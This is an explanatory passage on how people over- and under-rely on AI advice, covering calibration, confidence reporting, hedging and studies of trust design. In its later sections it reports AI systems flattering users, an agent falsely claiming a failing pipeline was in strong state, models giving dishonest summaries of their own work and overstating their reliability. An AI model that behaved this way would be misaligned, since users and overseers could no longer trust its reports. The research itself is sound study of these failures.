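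Gideon Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a person who surrenders adopts the AI's decision as their own without realizing that they have handed it over. This differs from preemption. If the woman with the house writes down 60 hours because the chatbot has done better than she has on thirty jobs, she knows whose estimate it is and what would make her stop relying on it. But Shaw and Nave did not measure whether participants knew they were deferring, or how hard they thought about the answers. They counted any adoption of a wrong answer as surrender, and this happened 73% of the time when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. That would include somebody who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The figure is a good measure of over-reliance, but it doesn't show how much of it was thoughtless.

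Nave also says that a good AI system should help people when it is right and not harm them when it is wrong. No adviser can achieve this alone, because it depends partly on how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether people would admit that they had no answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got the questions wrong.

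| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

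Without money at stake, people with AI answered only 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Experiment 2 measured their confidence, which was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

When money was at stake, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer, so it made sense to answer only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Experiment 3, people without AI were right on 27% of the questions and wrong on 32%, and lost about half a cent per question. People with AI were right on 16% and wrong on 76%, and lost about 6 cents per question. Marcoccia and colleagues found no sign that AI weakened the effect of the stakes on people's willingness to decline, although they had predicted it would. When AI was available, the stakes made people ask it less often and answer more accurately,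 but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about AI in general, because the researchers built it into the questions. Participants almost never saw correct advice, so these experiments, unlike the puzzles, can't be used to calculate a break-even point. The researchers also tested three leading models, which all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

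The scoring may have exaggerated the drop a little. When the question was which vehicle a character drives, the scorers accepted "a car" as well as the full answer, a blue Toyota Aygo. A participant who guessed vaguely could therefore be marked correct, while one who copied the AI's more specific answer, "Fiat 500", was marked wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool". This does not follow, because whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe about the tool, and the participants had no reason to think that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. If you ask a friend who claims to have seen the film, you can reasonably give the friend's answer instead of saying "I don't know", even if the friend turns out to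 have misremembered.

The experiments show that people hardly distinguish between knowing an answer and having just been given one. People with AI also gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some must have given up an answer, or a sensible guess, that would have been correct. In Experiment 4, participants received advice they hadn't asked for, much as people do when a search engine puts an AI summary above its results. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might still say "I don't know" more often with an AI that is usually right. That seems unlikely unless people can sense when an answer is wrong, but nobody has tested it.

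### Friendly answers

A conversational style can also make people trust a chatbot more. *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar's experiment with a health assistant that gave false information, also varied how conversational the assistant was. People trusted the information more when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that this style weakens the "negative machine heuristic", the common assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions, and so removes one reason for doubt. Sundar told McVerry that a chatbot's reply also seems tailored to the user because it is so specific to the question.

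That experiment measured how credible people found the information, while Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, looked at what people did with it. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often.

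Whether people checked the answers depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some always checked, wrongly assuming that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never saw a need to. Yazan and colleagues paid participants for each question they answered, right or wrong, so people had little reason to change their habits.

### Fluency, effort, expertise and self-doubt

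Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that one reason people accept AI answers is that fluent wording makes them feel they know enough to answer. The best evidence for this kind of mechanism comes from the experiments on conversational style, in which researchers varied how friendly the AI sounded but kept the false claims, though friendliness is not quite the same as fluency. In the film experiments, everyone with AI saw similarly fluent answers, so we can't tell from them how many people would have accepted "Fiat 500" without the fluent wording.

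Saving effort is an obvious explanation, and the results with payment support it. When answers earned money, people asked the AI less and rejected more of its mistakes. Other results fit this explanation less well. People with only 30 seconds to solve a puzzle had the most to gain from a shortcut, but they did not use the chatbot more. Students with Skitka's aid found the task just as difficult as students without it and reported trying just as hard, yet they missed far more of the events that the aid did not announce. They seem to have stopped watching the gauges without feeling that they were making less effort.

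A third possibility is that people defer to AI because it looks like an expert. In Study 1, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that when a chatbot displays its "reasoning", people start to see it as something that thinks. But they would defer to it only if they also saw it as more competent than themselves. The argument is plausible, but the article doesn't test it. It cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them against the source, but those who don't check could equally be saving effort.

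Looking like an expert also differs from the other explanations because it can be a good reason to defer. Chatbots are better than most people at many things. Trusting a chatbot for this reason is reasonable only where it has a good record, and at least some models don't have one on obscure details in films.

Finally, people may accept AI answers because they doubt themselves. Grawitch's *The Judgment Problem Behind AI* describes a study in which participants decided which supplies would best help them survive on the moon, and could use an AI's recommendations. Those who rated their own expertise higher were less likely to use the AI, but they did no better at the task. Self-doubt would be a sound reason to defer if the people who doubted themselves most also knew the least, but that wasn't the case in this study.

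Self-doubt may also help reconcile people's high acceptance of AI answers with egocentric discounting. In the classic experiments, people first commit to an estimate and have their own reasons for it, whereas someone asked about a minor character's hairstyle often has neither an answer nor a reason. The kind of question matters too. A person estimating hours can move 48% of the way towards the advice, but a person asked about a hairstyle has to choose one answer, so she will switch completely if she trusts the AI's answer even slightly more than her own. Very high rates of following AI answers on such questions therefore don't show that people give AI nearly all the weight.

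These mechanisms can operate together, and no experiment described here separates them. Researchers could separate them by varying one thing at a time, for instance by paying people without telling them their results, or telling them the AI's track record without changing how it talks. The difference matters in practice because people who are only saving effort would probably take more care when an answer is important, while people who doubt themselves may rely on AI most when the stakes are highest.

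People who rely on AI because they doubt themselves can also become more dependent on it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports that some software engineering students who depended heavily on AI felt they lacked the knowledge to do parts of the work themselves. When two of them got stuck, they turned to AI again instead of repairing their understanding. This worked for one, because another model explained the error concisely. The other watched the AI change many things at once and couldn't tell whether it was on the right track. These are a few students' own accounts, so they can't show how common the pattern is. But Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who had come to rely on AI during endoscopies became worse at finding problems without it. As people get worse at a task, a less accurate AI becomes worth consulting, so someone who has lost a skill may be right to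 depend on a system she would have been right to ignore before.

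## Whether to believe an AI about its own reliability

Someone who can't check a chatbot's answer can ask how sure it is of that answer. If the woman with the house asks, the chatbot may reply that it is 90% confident the job will take between 55 and 65 hours. She could also ask it for a broader capability assessment of itself, such as whether it is any good at planning work on churches. Accurate replies would save her months of record-keeping.

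Researchers test the first kind of self-report by collecting many answers with a stated confidence and counting how many are right. A model is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. Researchers test the second kind by asking a model to estimate its chance of completing a task, then having it try.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give confidence scores that don't help anyone decide which answers to accept. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Deciding which answers to accept requires discrimination, which means that confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure it as the chance that a randomly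 chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score 50%, and a model that always gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones would score 100%.

### What models know and what users learn from them

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure the model's confidence, but users normally don't see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this measure with people's confidence in the models' answers. Participants read a question and an explanation by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, then estimated the chance that the model's answer was right.

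The models' hidden confidence scored 75% to 78% on discrimination, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. On multiple-choice questions, they also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' hidden confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that was missing from their ordinary explanations.

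### When a model puts a number on its confidence

Users of current chatbots can ask for the probability that an answer is right, as a percentage. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for such percentages on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Guessing randomly among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models did worse than random guessing.

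The near-tie with the volunteer makes the models' self-knowledge look better than it was, because the Brier score also depends on how many answers are right. Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Varying its confidence improved that score by 0.040. The volunteer was right on only 70.5% and would have scored 0.208 with the same method, but varying confidence improved that by 0.103. This volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, evidently had a better idea than Gemini of which of their own answers were right, but one person can't represent people in general.

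A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may not be on another. Opus 4.6 was one of the two best models in *ConfidenceBench*, but *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that it had a calibration error of 32 points on a corrected version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions. The error was 40 points on the original version, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from faults in the test, since a wrong answer key penalizes a model for being confident and right.

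The same percentage can also mean different things from different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average confidence was only 89%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found an extreme case on one narrow task. For five of six models, stated confidence either was unrelated to which answers were right or tended to be higher for wrong ones. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the number was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

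The woman could correct for some of this by writing down the chatbot's stated confidence along with its estimates. If only 18 of 30 jobs fall within its "90%" ranges, she can treat its 90% as roughly 60%. This would correct its confidence on average, but if the chatbot always states 90%, she still wouldn't know which estimates to doubt.

### Predicting success at a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do.

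Barkan and his colleagues then tested how this overconfidence affected the models' decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly what it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Each model could see its earlier results. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made money, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

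In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted 100 difficult software repairs, and a second agent running on the same model reviewed each result. The first three rows of the table show the reviewers' average estimates, made after seeing the work. The last row comes from a mathematics study in which the model gave its estimates before starting.

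| Model | Task | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software repairs | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

For all three models, agents that had seen only the task were slightly better at telling successful repairs from failed ones than agents that had also seen the finished repair. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and his colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent identified the main risk beforehand and estimated a 45% chance of success. After seeing the code, the reviewer estimated 82%, and the repair failed. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes similar optimism during a task. A research agent reported "Pipeline is in strong state" when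 its program was scoring about 17, while the standard method it was supposed to improve on scored 3,395.

Asking the reviewers to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence fell about equally for good and bad repairs, so it got no better at telling them apart. The other two models' confidence fell more for bad repairs, though again the samples were small. A user loses little by asking a chatbot what might be wrong with its answer, and the reply may include a fault that the user can check.

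In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. Of the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, its estimates implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled nine. Settling nine was a remarkable achievement for an AI, but the forecast was very poor. Letting the model choose the problems may have widened the gap. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the problems it lists will tend to be those where it overestimated its chances.

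The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it gave at least a 75% chance (24%), and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for a few problems should start with those the model rated highest, without expecting most of them to be solved.

Training can reduce a model's overconfidence, but it may not help the model tell which tasks it is likely to get wrong. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained image-interpreting models to predict their own accuracy. On kinds of task left out of the training, their average prediction was 13 to 16 points too high before training and within 2 points of their actual accuracy afterwards. But models trained on their own results learned no more about which kinds of task they would find hard than models trained on another model's results.

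### Why training can reward confident guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a student should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess.

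They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0, there is no penalty for errors, so any guess with a chance of being right gains points on average. With *t* = 0.75, an error loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2 by mistake.) A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

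Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40. Under the usual scoring, each right answer earns one point and wrong answers carry no penalty. The model would average 57 points on the first group, and guessing on the rest would add 12, for a total of 69. An honest model that admitted it didn't know the other 40 answers would average only 57. If each wrong answer instead lost 3 points, the first group would yield 57 − 9 = 48 points, and guessing on the rest would add 12 − 84 = −72. The guessing model would then average −24, while the honest one would average 48.

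This explains why a model guesses, but not why it would state 98% confidence in the guess, since these tests ignore stated confidence. People's preferences may better explain the high confidence. Companies commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Different scoring would also have a drawback, because a model that can't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones must withhold some of both to reduce its errors. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. Its discrimination score, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 71%, which is typical of published results. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. They suggest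 that it should instead give doubtful answers and express the doubt.

### Hedged answers

An AI's expressions of doubt help only if users respond to them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

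Steyvers and his colleagues also found that "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence, people's estimates of the model's accuracy were better calibrated and better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew too little to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can check the answer another way, as the woman could by measuring the walls again or asking a decorator.

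Adding "I'm not sure" to every answer would not help, for the same reason that always stating 60% does not. Yona and her coauthors think a hedge should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Users can check this by asking the same question in several new conversations. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Conflicting answers are a good reason for doubt, but consistent answers are weaker evidence of accuracy because a model can repeat the same mistake.

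### Answers that flatter the user

Chatbots can also mislead people about their reliability by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that training on human ratings encourages sycophancy, because raters prefer responses that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In their two experiments on conflicts between people, with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

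Users who like a flattering model therefore have little reason to look for the problem. Suppose the woman is right 70% of the time about whether a job will take more than 50 hours, and she tells the chatbot her opinion before asking for its opinion. If it agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement raises the chance that she is right only from 70% to 78% (7/3 × 1.5 = 3.5 to 1). In the earlier example, agreement from an independent source that was right 90% of the time raised it to 95%. She would do better to ask before giving her own opinion.

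### What AI makers promise, and whether models comply

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules against this behavior. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and is used in its training. Claude should be calibrated, which includes admitting ignorance and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also encourage users to think independently. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on an AI as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to how reliable it is. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic writes that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world".

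The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says a model can limit the harm from its mistakes by, among other things, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). In the February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz summarizes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" rank above "Express uncertainty", which is only a guideline that the context can override. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted its models to act like "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise.

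Much of the evidence on whether AI models follow their rules comes from the companies that make them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules. Anthropic reports honesty tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its own coding work in 4.6% of test cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

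An outside test was less favorable to the same model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first among the models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis for recalling facts, but only 15th for admitting ignorance or declining when it would otherwise answer wrongly. Both results can be right, because summarizing its code honestly requires a model to report work that is on record in the conversation, while declining a question about an obscure fact requires it to recognize the limits of what it learned in training. A user therefore can't assume that a model that is honest about its work will also admit when it doesn't know something.

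Asking a model whether it follows the rules is not much use either. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 model configurations behaved in nine sets of tests, such as how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behavior (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior just as well (0.28). The models therefore seemed to be drawing on general knowledge about AI instead of knowledge of themselves. They also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, and almost always denied that they would abandon correct answers. A user would learn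 more about whether a chatbot gives way under pressure by objecting to an answer known to be correct.

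## Trust that matches reliability: definition, measurement and ways to achieve it

A chatbot's account of itself is a poor guide to how much the woman with the house should trust it. Most people who design AI tools or study their users agree that she should aim for *calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is. This can require more trust or less. She may trust the chatbot too much on churches and too little on houses, in which case she should correct both.

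### From autopilots to chatbots

Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and actual performance, and traces the idea to a 1987 article by Bonnie Muir. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation for tasks it can't do well, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. These correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance.

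*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost some of the controllers' benefits.

Besides calibration, Lee and See want trust to have good *resolution*, meaning that it distinguishes clearly between more and less capable systems. Suppose the woman uses one chatbot that is right 95% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time, and expects them to be right 80% and 75% of the time. Her average expectation, 77.5%, is exactly correct, but she hardly distinguishes the very good chatbot from the poor one.

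Trust should also be *specific*. Functional specificity means trusting each of a system's functions according to how well the system performs it, so the woman wouldn't trust the chatbot on churches just because it has a good record on houses. Temporal specificity means that trust changes when the system's ability changes, for example when the company replaces the model or the chatbot can't search the web.

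People who are inclined to trust machines do not necessarily do worse by these standards. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment on automation whose reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though they say this needs more research.

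### Why the right average level of trust is not enough

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two users each say they trust it "80%" and follow 80 of its answers. When they reject an answer, they choose the other one.

One user picks at random which 80 of the 100 answers to follow. On average, she follows 64 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. She is right on those 64 and on the four wrong answers she rejects, so she scores 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The other user follows exactly the 80 right answers and scores 100%. Both users have the same level of trust, but only the second discriminates between right and wrong answers.

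The first user would have scored 80% by following every answer. She made the same mistake as the people who predict a green flash 75% of the time because the light is green 75% of the time. A user who knows how often the AI is wrong, but can't tell which answers are wrong, shouldn't reject answers at that rate.

Some discrimination may still not be enough. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of its wrong answers that a user rejects, and *b* the share of its right answers that she rejects. On yes-or-no questions, she gains (1 − *p*) × *a* by rejecting wrong answers and loses *p* × *b* by rejecting right ones. She does better than someone who always follows the AI only if

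*a* / *b* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

She must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one if the AI is right 80% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99% of the time.

### Measuring switching and holding firm

A person's stated trust in an AI system doesn't show whether her trust matches the system's reliability. As Raees and Papangelis point out, someone may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with her. Researchers therefore increasingly ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice.

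Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

In the earlier example, the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors. Both are right on 63 of 100 questions, only the AI on 27, and only the user on seven.

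| User | Switches when wrong and the AI right | Holds firm when right and the AI wrong | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 of 27 (0%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 70 |
| Always switches | 27 of 27 (100%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 90 |
| Switches cautiously | 18 of 27 (67%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 87 |
| Discriminates well | 25 of 27 (93%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 93 |

The cautious user does fairly well on both measures but scores lower than the user who always switches. Averaging the two percentages would hide this, because it would give the seven cases as much weight as the 27. The measures show what kind of mistake people make, but we also need to know how often each kind of case comes up.

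### Separating the wrong level of trust from the wrong choices

Neither measure shows how well anyone could have done with the information available. Perhaps nothing on the screen distinguished the seven cases from the 27. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and weighs it perfectly.

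Suppose ten of the 34 disagreements concern damp houses, and in those ten the user is right six times and the AI four. In the other 24, the AI is right 23 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in those 24 and the user's first answer on the damp houses, and scores 63 + 23 + 6 = 92.

| Decision-maker | Follows the AI in disagreements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 34 of 34 (100%) | 90 |
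| Ideal | 24 of 34 (71%) | 92 |
| Follows the AI in a random 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 84 |

Even the ideal decision-maker gets eight questions wrong, because the information isn't good enough to avoid those errors. Someone who always follows the AI loses two points by relying on it too often, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. The random follower relies on the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but loses eight points by doing so in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*.

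Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people over-relied on it, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust it less would hardly have helped.

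In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. An experiment like that can't show much about how well people and AI complement each other.

The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a computer can find coincidental patterns in the results. These patterns make the estimate too high, which exaggerates people's losses. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more conservative estimate and reached the same conclusions.

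### Explanations and sources

A trial by Schemmer and colleagues found no clear evidence that explanations help people reject an AI's wrong advice, though many researchers had hoped they would. The 200 participants judged 16 hotel reviews, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. People who had been wrong switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time with highlighting and 29.6% without it. People who had been right held firm against wrong advice 69.5% of the time with highlighting and 71.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

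Highlighting therefore reduced under-reliance, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.05), and people still switched to the AI's verdict far too rarely. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them, but its normal accuracy was 86%. At that accuracy, people who saw highlighting would score about 67% if they behaved the same way and the AI's errors were independent of theirs. They would score 86% by accepting every verdict.

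Other kinds of explanation have increased reliance on both good and bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to right advice but less likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its advice into one recommendation and by 3.8 points when it kept the parts separate. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, so there was no sign that explanations helped them recognize it.

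*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between decisions made with and without explanations. One would expect this if explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI. Persuasion helps when the AI is usually right and harms when it is usually wrong, so the average effect depends on which questions the researchers chose.

Sources look more promising than explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, whereas explanations increased reliance on both. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A source lets the reader check an answer without relying on the AI, though a broken link or unreliable page doesn't help.

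*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions said they relied less on the AI, while those who used its explanations said they relied more. Careful people may be more likely to look at the evidence, so this doesn't show that evidence makes people careful.

### Making people answer first

Designers can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. In the most common version, people give their own answer first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues compared designs that made people answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or request it. People over-relied on the AI less with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Companies that compete for users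 therefore have a reason not to adopt the most effective designs.

Answering before seeing the AI's prediction does not always help. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the defendant's profile, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. Committing to an answer may also make people hold on to it, since they tend to give their own estimates more weight than anyone else's. This protects them from wrong advice but also leads them to reject some correct advice.

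In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated numbers from pictures, then saw an AI's advice and answered again. The study tested three changes to the advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting the uncertain parts, and implying the answer without stating it. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, concludes from this trial that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior, and that obstacles can make people rely on AI less without helping them tell good advice from bad.

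How much a forcing method reduces over-reliance depends on its design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several methods with people using AI to help them write. Directing attention to the assumptions in the AI's plan led to the least over-reliance and asking "what if" questions led to the most, though the difference was modest. The methods did not differ significantly in under-reliance, so the first method is better than the second.

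Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found positive results for remedies including forcing methods and second opinions, but no effect for others, including the common kinds of explanation and displays of uncertainty. However, participants in 20 of the 22 experiments had no expertise in the task. Explanations might be more useful to people who do, as a decorator might get more from an explanation about damp plaster than someone who has never painted.

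### Showing the AI's uncertainty

Two recent trials suggest that showing users an AI's confidence does less than one might hope to help them choose which answers to follow, even if that confidence is somewhat informative.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one conversation with a chatbot. The question was about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as one that advised watering a snake plant every day. The researchers added a sign of high or low confidence to some screenshots, regardless of whether the answer was right.

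Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Those who saw a high-confidence label gave an average rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence label. The labels were arbitrary but affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. When participants learned whether the answer was right, the labels had no detectable effect on their trust, while correctness had a very large one.

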